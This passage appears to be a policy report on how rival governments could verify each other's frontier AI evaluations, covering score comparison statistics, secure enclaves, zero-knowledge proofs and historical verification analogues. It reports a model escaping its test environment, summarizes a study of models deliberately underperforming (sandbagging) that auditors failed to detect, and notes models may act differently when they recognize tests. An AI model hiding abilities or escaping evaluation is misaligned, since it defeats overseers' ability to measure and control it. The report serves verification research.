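Here x₁ and x₂ are the two scores, and U₁ and U₂ are the 95 percent uncertainties that the evaluators claim. If E is above 1 or below −1, the claimed uncertainties don't explain the gap. If the American evaluators score the reference model at 40 ± 5 and the Chinese evaluators score it at 52 ± 6, the size of E is 12/√61, or about 1.5. The two sides should then look for a cause, such as a different harness or easier tasks.

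Even if both evaluators are honest and estimate their uncertainties correctly, E will exceed 1 about one time in twenty, so a single result above 1 proves little. An evaluator can also lower E by overstating its uncertainty. If both had claimed ±15, the same 12-point gap would give an E of about 0.6, and nobody would investigate. The protocol therefore needs to limit the uncertainty each side can claim, which in practice means requiring a minimum number of tasks.

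If the gap exists because one secret task set is harder than the other, the governments can use it to convert scores. On the scale that relates a model's ability to task difficulty, 50 percent on the Chinese test would correspond to about 38 percent on the American one. This assumes that the tasks within each set are equally hard and that both teams made the same effort.

E doesn't show which evaluator is wrong. To find out, the organizer could prepare several versions of the reference model whose abilities it already knows and not tell the testers which is which. One version might solve 60 percent of the tasks, but only after testers worked hard to bring the ability out. If one country's testers reported 55 percent and the other's reported 25 percent, the second team would have missed more than half of what the model could do. The organizer should also include ordinary versions, to catch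 testers who report hidden abilities that aren't there.

The two governments would have to find an organizer they both trusted or prepare versions for each other. Either way, a rival would learn from a poor result that a country's evaluators are weak, which is useful intelligence. A good result would show only what the evaluators can do, because a government could send its best engineers to the reference round and its worst to test the domestic model. The protocol would therefore need to require the same team and budget for both.

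### Repeating the test

The most direct check is to test the model again after its release. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that outsiders can do this through a paid interface and see whether the model's performance roughly matches the earlier report. They note that developers often change a model between outside testing and release, so a different score doesn't necessarily mean anyone cheated.

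The recipient's testers can go much further with an open-weight model because they can build their own harness and take as long as they like. If Beijing had reported 20 to 40 percent and the same model later broke into 70 percent of comparable networks in American tests, Washington would know that the report was much too low, but not whether the cause was dishonesty or poor testing. Foreign evaluators already test leading Chinese models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 broke out of its test environment when Britain's AI Security Institute tested it.

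Beijing can't do the same with the leading closed American models, and the companies that sell them restrict access from China. Even a Chinese evaluator who got an account would reveal the test items by sending them to the company's servers. Washington could therefore check Beijing's reports a few months later, while Beijing could hardly check Washington's.

That imbalance may shrink, because China has begun to restrict releases. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a developer would need a license under the draft to export a model's weights if the model took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures. By Epoch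 AI's estimates, no released Chinese model had met the training condition by 20 October and only four had met the size condition. The ranking condition, however, could cover almost any leading model. Exporters must already register transfers of the listed technologies, although it isn't clear whether publishing weights counts as a transfer.

The draft doesn't ban open models. It would exempt technology that is already public, and *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that open-source exports could receive automatic licenses. The consultation ran until 15 November, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), and no final rules seem to have appeared by late November. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear it can stop the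 flow of open models, but isn't doing so yet.

Companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models before release. Reducing a model's abilities before release would also weaken repeat testing, because American testers could not use the public version to check a Chinese evaluator's report on the original.

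### Records and observers

Test records show what the model wrote, which tools it used and where it got stuck. A reviewer can use them to check whether the testers followed the rules and whether a practice network was broken. In the first joint test among friendly countries, shared records helped explain why Singapore's math score was too low. But full records would reveal even more than a full methods report, including the secret tasks.

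Sharing only a random sample of the records would reveal less. After the test, the recipient could pick 20 of the 500 attempts at random and receive the full records for only those, and the evaluator would stop using the tasks in them. If the evaluator had secretly used a weaker model in 50 of the attempts, the sample would include at least one of them about 88 percent of the time. That is well above the detection rate needed for deterrence in the earlier example, provided the recipient could recognize a false record.

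If a model's weights are open, each side could probably check whether the other's reported test outputs came from that model. Ong's *TOPLOC* describes a method that stores a compact trace of the model's internal calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Anyone with the weights can then check whether the stated model produced a given text, in much less time than the model took to generate it. In Ong's experiments, the method never accepted a false claim or rejected a true one. Beijing couldn't use it to check a closed American model because it wouldn't have the weights.

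Visiting observers could learn more than a sample of records would show, because they could watch the evaluators work and ask them why they had chosen a particular harness. The answers would tend to reveal inexperience. Scher and Thiergart think it may be difficult to give inspectors enough access to verify the model without exposing secrets, and inspectors may also struggle to confirm that the code they see is the code that is running. Lawfare argues for replacing inspectors with software, because people remember what they see, whereas both governments can inspect a program in advance to make sure it shares only what they have agreed to.

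An employee might reveal that a manager deliberately gave the job to the weakest team, which software can't detect. Scher and Thiergart recommend whistleblower programs and staff interviews to catch such violations. They also expect intelligence agencies to notice if a country widely uses models far better than those it reports. But they consider hacking one of the hardest uses to spot, so intelligence agencies may be least helpful there, even though hacking is the ability that worries both governments most.

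### Fingerprints and secure hardware

A Chinese evaluator could include in its report a cryptographic hash of the model file, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. When the developer published the weights, anyone could recalculate the hash and compare it with the one in the report. A match would confirm that the evaluator had reported on the same model, because changing even one parameter changes the hash, and it is practically impossible to construct a different file with the same hash.

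Fingerprints can also show whether an evaluator has changed its test. The evaluator could send the fingerprint of its secret tasks before testing, then disclose the tasks a year later, when it no longer needed them. If the disclosed tasks matched the fingerprint, the recipient would know that the evaluator hadn't substituted easier ones after seeing the results. A match wouldn't show that the evaluator had run the test. If the model were closed, foreigners would never receive the model file, so they couldn't check its fingerprint.

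Secure hardware could fill part of this gap. A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read the contents or secretly change them. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes certificates that let outsiders recognize its signature. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used enclaves to let one organization test another's closed model without either seeing the other's secrets. Their procedure, slightly simplified, has five steps:

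1. One party starts an enclave with software that both parties can inspect.
2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads and signs the list. The signed list is the attestation.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects.
4. The developer sends the enclave its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends its encrypted test items.
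5. Both approve the code. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

Trask and colleagues tested Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way on a single Nvidia H100 chip. They used unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful requests, and ran another test with Singapore's AI safety institute. They don't report how long the tests took or what they cost, but cite an Nvidia estimate of less than 5 percent extra computing. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Legal agreements and code review slowed the Google project more than the hardware did.

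In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in an enclave on ordinary processors because their hardware didn't support enclaves on AI chips. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on an unprotected AI chip, and cost about 48 times as much per token. The team also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, which can lower the score that the check is supposed to confirm. The compressed version got 51.4 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the full version, although part of the gap came from a difference in how much text each could handle.

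Under reciprocal testing, the model and the tasks would belong to the same country, so the enclave wouldn't need to hide either from the other's owner. The foreign government would need only the attestation, which would be evidence that a model with a stated fingerprint had taken a test with a stated fingerprint. The software could also count attempts and spending, so the foreign government could check most of an evaluator's statement of effort. To link the report to the product, the developer would have to show that its commercial service runs the same file. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that proving which version of a model is running already looks technically feasible.

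### Why governments might not trust the chip

The Google test relied on concessions that rival governments probably wouldn't make. The evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. If a Chinese report used the same arrangement, Washington would have to trust a certificate from the Chinese company whose model was being tested.

Another problem with using enclaves for reciprocal testing is that the government with a reason to falsify the result would have the machine in its own building. An agency that extracted the secret key from one chip could sign any result it liked. Enclaves mainly protect a customer from a cloud company, and Trask and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the company and the chip's manufacturer won't work together to break it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that recent designs have given up some resistance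 to physical attack in exchange for speed. Scher and Thiergart add that Nvidia doesn't design its enclaves to withstand advanced physical attacks and that AI chips haven't had enough real-world testing for anyone to be confident in them. If the flaws can't be repaired in existing chips, they write, a secure replacement could take several years.

The choice of chip manufacturer is another problem. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are American, so Beijing might suspect that Washington could make them certify false results, and Washington would have the same fear about a Chinese chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several kinds of hardware and letting each party decide which attestation to trust. However, a breach of any one enclave could then leak the secrets. The testing country could limit that risk by keeping the machines off any network and carrying the signed results out by hand.

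Bucknall and colleagues think verification suits joint research between rivals, but warn that one side could plant a hidden weakness in jointly built infrastructure. China's draft export rules could also complicate such work, because running a covered model abroad would count as an export, The Straits Times reports. Chinese weights might therefore need a license to enter an enclave in a neutral country.

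Model size is becoming less of an obstacle. Scher and Thiergart wrote that Nvidia's H100 supported enclaves on only one chip at a time. Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems also encrypt the links between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The largest models need many machines, and Trask and colleagues have not yet tried a setup of that size. They also have not tested an agent that breaks into practice networks. To confirm such a test, the attestation would have to cover the networks and tools as well as the model.

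### Proofs without a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. When the model answers a prompt, a program turns the calculation into a set of equations and produces a proof that those weights give that answer to that prompt. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the answer can check the proof on an ordinary computer. If the answer came from another model, the check should fail.

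Such proofs used to be impractically slow for large models. One earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Anthropic's FlashProve, released on 2 November 2026, proves about 110 tokens a second for the same model on one H100, or about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Producing the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

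FlashProve can't yet confirm a realistic hacking test. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at once and doesn't cover answers generated with random choice, which most models normally use. By default, each proof covers only the next token after a given text. FlashProve also proves the output of a stand-in model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that this stand-in isn't the model customers use, and that the two can diverge in long texts. His alternative checks random parts of the original calculation, but at default settings it would accept a reply even if the provider had skipped nearly half of the work.

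*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves whole replies and handles up to 16,384 tokens. On one chip, proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. The proofs gradually leak the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. It also uses a stand-in for the model that computes in whole numbers, which chose the same most likely next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. On two newer Qwen models, the stand-ins scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and math, so the effect on a summary result might be small.

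If each of 500 hacking attempts used 2.5 million tokens, proving all of them at Sable's price would cost about $20,000 and take 100 chips a little over three days. A larger model would cost more, but governments could afford that, or they could prove only a random sample. Working memory is a bigger obstacle than money, because an agent's can grow far beyond 16,384 tokens during an attempt. The proof also covers only the model's text, so the evaluator could still have given the model a broken tool or an unusually secure network.

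### Detecting weak effort

Neither an attestation nor a proof shows whether better testers would have drawn more capability out of the model. A test run on secure hardware produces an authentic record even if it was done carelessly.

Experiments on detecting hidden ability are discouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the British institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which scored lower on some tests than they could have. A second team had to identify which models were underperforming. After 160 hours of work, it had classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three ordinary ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, which was still worse than guessing.

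The second team had the models on its own computers, whereas a government that received only a score band would have almost nothing to examine. The experiment was small, with one team of investigators and ten models, including those in an easier trial round. It also tested a slightly different problem, in which an ability was hidden in the model and the testers tried to find it. Hidden abilities are a real danger in reciprocal testing too, because a developer could deceive its own country's evaluator, which would then unknowingly send a false report abroad.

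Investigators did bring out the missing ability by training the underperforming models on a single correct example of a test question, after which every one of them reached its full score. Some ordinary models also improved, so the method is better at finding a model's true ability than at detecting deliberate underperformance. A protocol could require evaluators to train a copy of the model on a few worked examples and report the resulting score too. American testers could do the same with open Chinese models after release.

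The method might not work as well on hacking, because Taylor and colleagues tested it on questions with clear correct answers. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, which could make their real abilities harder to bring out than in the experiment. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone will be able to prove that testers have brought out enough of a very advanced model's abilities.

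Governments could still get some evidence of effort if each had two domestic teams test every model separately and reported both scores. No foreigner would need access to the model. A large gap between the scores would suggest that at least one team had missed something. But the teams would have to not share their methods, and a government that wanted a low score could tell both teams to try less hard.

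## Parallel national testing that works: chemicals, measurement standards and school exams

Governments already rely on tests that other countries run at home. Regulators accept chemical safety studies from foreign laboratories, measurement institutes recognize each other's calibrations, and education ministries compare exam scores that each country collects from its own pupils. All three arrangements have lasted at least 25 years. The United States takes part in all of them, but China does not take part in the chemical system.

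### Chemical safety studies

In the 1970s, some governments discovered that laboratories had sent them fraudulent safety studies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, wrote common rules for laboratories and in 1981 required its members to accept each other's test data. The OECD (2015) describes this system, called Mutual Acceptance of Data, as "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere".

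The shared protocol has two parts. Test Guidelines explain how to run a particular test, such as one for toxicity. The Principles of Good Laboratory Practice apply to every study and cover who is responsible for it, which procedures the laboratory must write down, and how it keeps its raw data. Regulators abroad receive the study data, far more than the summary result shared in reciprocal testing. They can't ask the laboratory to repeat the study, but they can interpret the data differently, require further tests or keep the product off the market.

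Each country's inspectors visit its own laboratories and audit their studies, sometimes long after the work has finished. About once every ten years, two or three inspectors from other countries watch a national team carry out a full inspection. They report on how well the team follows the rules and do not judge whether a chemical is safe.

A country that hasn't passed this evaluation must accept data from countries that have, but those countries don't have to accept its data. The OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes which participate in the Mutual Acceptance Data* lists Chile, Colombia, Iceland and Luxembourg among the members in this position. This mainly hurts a country's laboratories, because their studies are worth less to customers who sell abroad.

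The United States takes part in the OECD's system for mutual acceptance of data through the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration. The OECD's *Mutual Acceptance of Data System* lists seven participants from outside the organization, including India, Brazil and Singapore, but not China. Chinese officials have attended meetings as observers since 2005 and expressed interest in joining in 2008, according to *China in Talks to Join the OECD System*, a note from about 2013 by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. At that time, China was discussing provisional membership, which would have required it to accept foreign data. That may have conflicted with its rule that certain environmental tests be done in China. ChemLinked's *China Pesticide Registration*, a trade report on an official's 2017 talk, said that China would no longer accept foreign pesticide data unilaterally,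 which suggests that it wanted something in return.

Some Chinese laboratories have invited foreign inspectors on their own initiative. Belgium inspected and certified five in 2011. The Standards Council of Canada first recognized a laboratory at China's national disease control center in 2021, according to its *Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) Program Areas of Recognition* (2024). Polish inspectors examined two sites belonging to the testing company JOINN in September 2025. Other countries still don't have to accept these laboratories' data, because China is outside the system. But the visits show that Chinese laboratories, including a government one, will open their records to foreigners when recognition benefits them.

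In reciprocal testing, CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab would act as the laboratories, but neither country appears to have a separate body to audit their tests as a national inspector would. If each government appointed one, foreign observers could watch it audit a test of an old open-weight model and learn how strict its auditors were without seeing a new model or any secret tasks.

### The kilogram

A country's measurement institute keeps the standards against which its laboratories and factories check their instruments. In the United States this is NIST, which also houses CAISI, and in China it is the National Institute of Metrology (NIM). The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, coordinates an arrangement under which institutes recognize each other's standards and certificates. Institutes from 38 countries signed it in 1999, and it covered 258 institutes by January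 2021, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021).

The text of the agreement, CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), relies on "key comparisons", in which several institutes measure the same quantity by an agreed procedure. From their results, the organizers calculate a reference value, x_R. An institute that measured x then has a "degree of equivalence" of

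D = x − x_R

The BIPM publishes each institute's D under its name, with the uncertainty at the 95 percent confidence level. Anyone can therefore look up how accurately each one measured in the comparison.

NIST and NIM both took part in a comparison of the kilogram in 2019. That year the kilogram's definition changed from a metal cylinder to a constant of nature, so a sufficiently skilled institute can now establish the unit with its own equipment. BIPM's *CCM.M-K8.2019* gives these results, in milligrams:

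| Institute | Deviation from the reference value | 95% uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| NIST (United States) | 0.000 | 0.052 |
| NIM (China) | −0.012 | 0.090 |
| NMIJ (Japan) | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| NRC (Canada) | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| PTB (Germany) | −0.021 | 0.021 |
| BIPM | 0.025 | 0.097 |
| KRISS (South Korea) | 0.072 | 0.214 |

The American and Chinese results differ by 0.012 milligrams, or 12 billionths of a kilogram. That difference scores about 0.1 on the E formula used in proficiency testing, where a score of 1 would call for an investigation. NIST used a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force, and NIM used a related but different instrument called a joule balance. BIPM's *CCM.M-K8.2021* reports that NIM's 2021 result was 0.017 milligrams from the reference value, again well within its uncertainty. Both institutes joined eight others in a third round, described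 in BIPM's *CCM.M-K8.2024*.

Canada and Germany claimed the smallest uncertainties in 2019, yet their results were three times as far apart as the American and Chinese ones. Physicists have defined the kilogram exactly, but the results vary more than the claimed uncertainties can explain, so institutes don't yet base their calibrations on their own version of it alone. They use an agreed "consensus value", which the BIPM calculated for 2026 as the average of the reference values from the three comparisons. Its uncertainty is 0.020 milligrams.

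If an institute can't explain a significant deviation, the database records it, and the institute must withdraw the affected service or claim a larger uncertainty for it. AI evaluators could follow the same rule. In the earlier example of a reference model, one country's testers reported 40 ± 5 and the other's 52 ± 6. If they never found the cause of the gap, they could each widen their uncertainty to about ±8.5, the smallest equal value that would cover it. Their later reports would have to use wider score bands, and neither side would have to accuse the other of cheating.

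The kilogram comparisons also had enough participants to show which results were unusual, which a comparison between two evaluators cannot do. If Britain, Singapore and Japan tested the same open-weight reference model, an outlier would be easier to spot, though they could all share a mistake. Beijing might object that most of the extra testers were American allies.

An institute could use its best staff for a comparison and give ordinary customers worse service. The arrangement tries to prevent this by requiring institutes to list the accuracy that customers ordinarily get and to have a system for ensuring quality. Experts from other institutes may also visit. AI evaluators have no outside customers who would notice if their routine work was worse.

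The arrangement is not a treaty and creates no legal obligations. Institute directors sign with their governments' approval and can leave with six months' notice. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could use a similar document, but they would start with less shared experience than the measurement institutes had, because the joint AI tests began only in 2024, without China. According to the arrangement's text, confidence in measurements already existed "to a large extent", and the first published results drew on comparisons going back to about 1988.

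### School exams and the choice of provinces

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in math, science and reading. Each country tests its own pupils under OECD rules, using translations of a common set of questions. Quality monitors observe the testing, and the OECD decides whether the data are comparable before publishing them. The American education researcher Loveless explains that organizers pick schools at random, then pick pupils at random within those schools, so a ministry can't choose only its best pupils.

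The Chinese government can, however, choose which provinces to enter. According to Loveless's account, reprinted by Ravitch (2019) in *Tom Loveless*, pupils in 12 Chinese provinces took the PISA tests in 2009, some of them in rural areas, but the public saw only Shanghai's scores. Three years later the BBC reported that the Chinese government had not allowed the OECD to publish the rest, and they were still unavailable in December 2019. Andreas Schleicher, who runs PISA for the OECD, said that some very poor areas had scored close to the OECD average, but outsiders could not check this without the scores.

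A second dispute followed the 2018 tests. In 2015, the Chinese entry of Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Guangdong ranked sixth in math, tenth in science and 27th in reading. In 2018, the wealthy province of Zhejiang replaced Guangdong, and the new group came first in all three subjects. Neither the OECD nor the Chinese authorities explained the switch, according to NORRAG, a network of education researchers. Loveless calculated that a country's score typically changes by about 10 points between rounds, while the Chinese scores changed by at least six times as much.

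Replacing Guangdong with Zhejiang might not account for the whole 60-point rise. If Guangdong made up half of the 2015 average and Zhejiang scored as well as the other three provinces, Guangdong would have to have been 120 points behind the others for the swap alone to raise the average that much. Schulte notes that only combined data are available for the 2015 provinces, so researchers can't measure the gaps between them. Two governments that exchanged only summary results could have the same trouble explaining a sudden change in a score.

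The OECD responded that it never claimed to measure the whole country. Its report on the 2018 results says that the four provinces are "far from representing China as a whole", though each is about as large as a typical OECD country. The PIE News' *China's PISA not representative, say experts* notes that people often read the results as national scores anyway. Loveless also argues that even the provincial scores are too high, because China's household registration system pushes many migrant workers' children out of city schools before they reach 15.

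The same four provinces took part in 2025, with more than 12,000 pupils, and scored 612 in math and 597 in science, according to 欧's *透视PISA中国成绩单* (2026), an article in a Chinese education newspaper. The United States scored 463 in math and 502 in science, according to Mint's *OECD PISA 2025 rankings* (2026). It has continued to take part despite such unflattering comparisons. Chinese experts also use the results to discuss problems at home, and one quoted by 欧 called for attention to a fall in the four provinces' reading scores since 2018. Both governments can evidently tolerate some bad news about their schools when it helps improve them.

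Governments could leave out AI models, much like the missing provinces. Beijing could follow every testing rule and still report only on companies whose models it expected to look harmless, while Washington could leave out the models that American companies use internally. Random sampling wouldn't help, because each country has only a few frontier models and the most dangerous one matters most. The protocol could instead require each government to list every model it will test before it sees any results. A government could still withhold a bad result, but the other side would know that a result was missing.

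### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

These arrangements work under conditions that frontier AI mostly doesn't share.

| Condition | Chemicals | Kilogram | School exams | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What testers measure is stable | Yes | Yes | Changes slowly | No |
| Methods are settled | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Only in part |
| Cheating brings little gain | No | Yes | Prestige at most | No |
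| Members gain by taking part | Lower testing costs | Recognized certificates | Comparisons that help schools | Warnings, but little for companies |

Unlike a kilogram's mass, which doesn't change with a better balance, a model's score can rise with a better harness, as Astra's did. Evaluators therefore have no fixed number to find.

Models also change too quickly for the chemical system's timetable. CAISSI has existed for three years, so under a ten-year cycle it might not yet have had its first evaluation. An old reference model stays the same, but a team that can test a two-year-old model well may not know how to test a new one that works on its own for days. The two countries would probably have to replace the reference model every year and test the old and new models together once at each change, so that results can be compared across years.

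Common rules for running a laboratory depend less on settled test methods. The principles of good laboratory practice don't prescribe a scientific approach, and the OECD says this is why they also cover kinds of tests nobody foresaw when it wrote them. American and Chinese evaluators could agree now to name the person responsible for each test, write down their procedures and archive the raw records. In the joint exercise on AI agents, testers used such records to find missing files and broken services. If a model that had passed turned out to be dangerous, a domestic auditor could also use the archive to investigate years later.

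The chemical system shows that mutual acceptance can work even when companies have a strong incentive to cheat. A company can make a great deal of money from a false safety study, and the system's laboratory rules exist because of fraud. But the study has to satisfy inspectors from the company's own country, who usually gain much less from the fraud. In reciprocal testing, the government itself may want the low score, and it would also employ the evaluator and any auditor. Foreign observers might catch a careless auditor, but they would find it much harder to catch one who followed the rules only while being watched.

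The benefits are also harder to reproduce with AI models. The OECD estimates that mutual acceptance of chemical data saves governments and producers more than €309 million a year, largely because a study done in one country replaces tests in others. A Chinese report would replace very little American testing, since Washington would still want to test open-weight models itself. An American report on a closed model would be more valuable to Beijing, but the American company would gain nothing from it.

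That weakens the penalty for poor testing. A chemical laboratory loses business if other countries stop accepting its country's data, so it has a reason to want strict inspectors. An AI developer would lose nothing if Washington or Beijing stopped trusting the other's reports, and might even welcome it. The governments could change this by making acceptance commercially valuable. For example, Washington could waive part of a security review for a Chinese model that had passed a recognized Chinese test. Chinese developers would then have a reason to want a credible evaluator, but American officials would be very unlikely to agree until that evaluator had done good work for several years.

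## Checks between distrustful governments: nuclear tests, company audits and aircraft

The American government has tried several times to check a rival's tests without trusting the people who ran them. In 1988, its scientists measured a nuclear explosion at a Soviet test site. In 2022, its inspectors read the files of Chinese auditors after more than a decade of obstruction. It also spent years watching Chinese officials certify a passenger jet, but gained much less from it. Each time, access depended on what the other government stood to lose by refusing.

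### Soviet tests that looked too big

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they kept to the limit, but the US Senate didn't approve the treaty until 1990, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives a history of the dispute. Its account of officials' motives is partisan, because Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that wanted tighter limits on testing.

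Nobody could hide an explosion that large. Seismic stations around the world recorded the shaking, and analysts converted it into a yield, the energy released, with a formula of the form

M = A + B log q + bias correction

where M is the seismic magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants worked out from explosions of known size. The Americans had derived their constants from their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy, while the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and solid and transmits it well. A Soviet explosion therefore looked bigger than a Nevada explosion of the same size. The United States had already seen this effect at home, when the Nevada formula put an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965 at 300 kilotons.

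In 1977 an Air Force scientific panel agreed that analysts needed to correct for bias in their estimates of Soviet tests, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating the tests. The American government then accused Moscow of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit throughout the 1980s. The *Executive Summary* of a report on seismic monitoring by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1988) found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have best estimates above the limit. The same methods put about as many American tests over it.

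Random error alone could make an honest country look guilty. Officials described the seismic estimates as accurate to a "factor of two", meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If a country set off ten explosions of exactly 150 kilotons, there would be about a 90 percent chance that at least one would measure above 200. With a factor of 1.3, the chance would fall to about 15 percent.

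Defense Department witnesses drew a different conclusion from the same uncertainty, telling Congress that the treaty could not stop the Soviet Union from occasionally testing at 300 to 450 kilotons. But a country that cheated could not control the direction of the measurement error. A 300-kiloton explosion had only one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and it was just as likely to measure above 600.

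### Measuring the same explosion

In 1984 Ronald Reagan proposed measuring Soviet tests on site with an American technique called CORRTEX. Workers drill a second hole about ten meters from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable, and instruments on the surface record how fast it shortens. Scientists calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. The Reagan administration claimed, based on four trials in Nevada, that the technique was accurate within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons. But at around 150 kilotons, a one-meter error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

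Soviet negotiators preferred seismic methods. Don Eilers, who helped develop CORRTEX at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls in *Side-by-Side as Equals* (Los Alamos Science, 1996) that for a year and a half the two delegations in Geneva did little but look at each other across a table. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to measure one explosion in each country together, in what they called the Joint Verification Experiment. In January 1988 Eilers and his colleagues became the first Americans to visit a Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

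Both sides also tested how rock from the Nevada site responded to shock, because different results would have led them to calculate different yields from the same cable data. Their results matched closely. They measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The two sides exchanged their data, and according to Eilers, their on-site measurements agreed well both times.

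In Nevada, however, CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, which was awkward for Washington. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140, which it said was the planned yield. An American ambassador insisted that the explosion was clearly below the limit, and he may well have been right. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 is compatible with any yield from about 125 to 212 kilotons. CORRTEX could therefore raise the same kind of false alarm as the seismic estimates that American officials wanted it to replace.

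The Office of Technology Assessment had concluded three months earlier that seismic methods could become about as accurate as CORRTEX. Analysts could combine measurements of several kinds of seismic wave. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√Z)

so three methods with a factor of two give about 1.5. That reduces only random error. To remove the error caused by geology, analysts needed the true yields of some explosions at the Soviet site. The treaty required both governments to exchange such figures after ratification, but many experts questioned their value because nobody could verify them. One or two on-site measurements would provide figures that the Americans had obtained themselves. Analysts could then use them to correct their estimates of every later Soviet test without going back.

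Some later evidence supported this. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of four Soviet tests, and seismic measurements made in Norway matched all four to within a factor of 1.3. But the sample was small, and the yields were Moscow's own figures. The American government had yields for six more tests, including the joint experiment, but refused to release them even though Moscow had given permission.

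### What Moscow wanted and what both sides hid

Washington had leverage because it could withhold ratification and further arms control. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests and stopped Soviet testing for 19 months from August 1985, but Reagan declined to join him. A Soviet foreign ministry official said that Soviet negotiators mostly tried not to offend the Americans after that, because Moscow wanted agreements on strategic weapons and on conventional forces in Europe.

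Some American officials insisted on CORRTEX partly because it would delay a complete ban on nuclear tests. The technique works only if the host announces a test and lets foreigners in, so it cannot detect secret tests under a ban. A former Pentagon official said after leaving office that opponents of a ban saw this limitation as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX postponed the ban. Van der Vink and Paine suspect that Soviet weapons scientists welcomed it for the same reason. Either government could similarly stall an AI agreement by demanding a kind of proof that it knew would take years to develop.

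A cable beside a nuclear bomb can pick up signals that reveal how the bomb works. The American and Soviet governments therefore limited what their instruments could record, and engineers from both countries designed devices to keep classified signals out of the cables. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, still shipped two oscilloscopes to Nevada that exceeded the agreed limit. Eilers thought Mikhailov did it to show off Soviet technology.

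The joint experiment took nine months from agreement to the second explosion, but bringing the treaty into force took much longer. According to Hecker (2017), who directed Los Alamos at the time, the two governments signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, six years after Reagan's proposal and 16 years after Nixon signed it.

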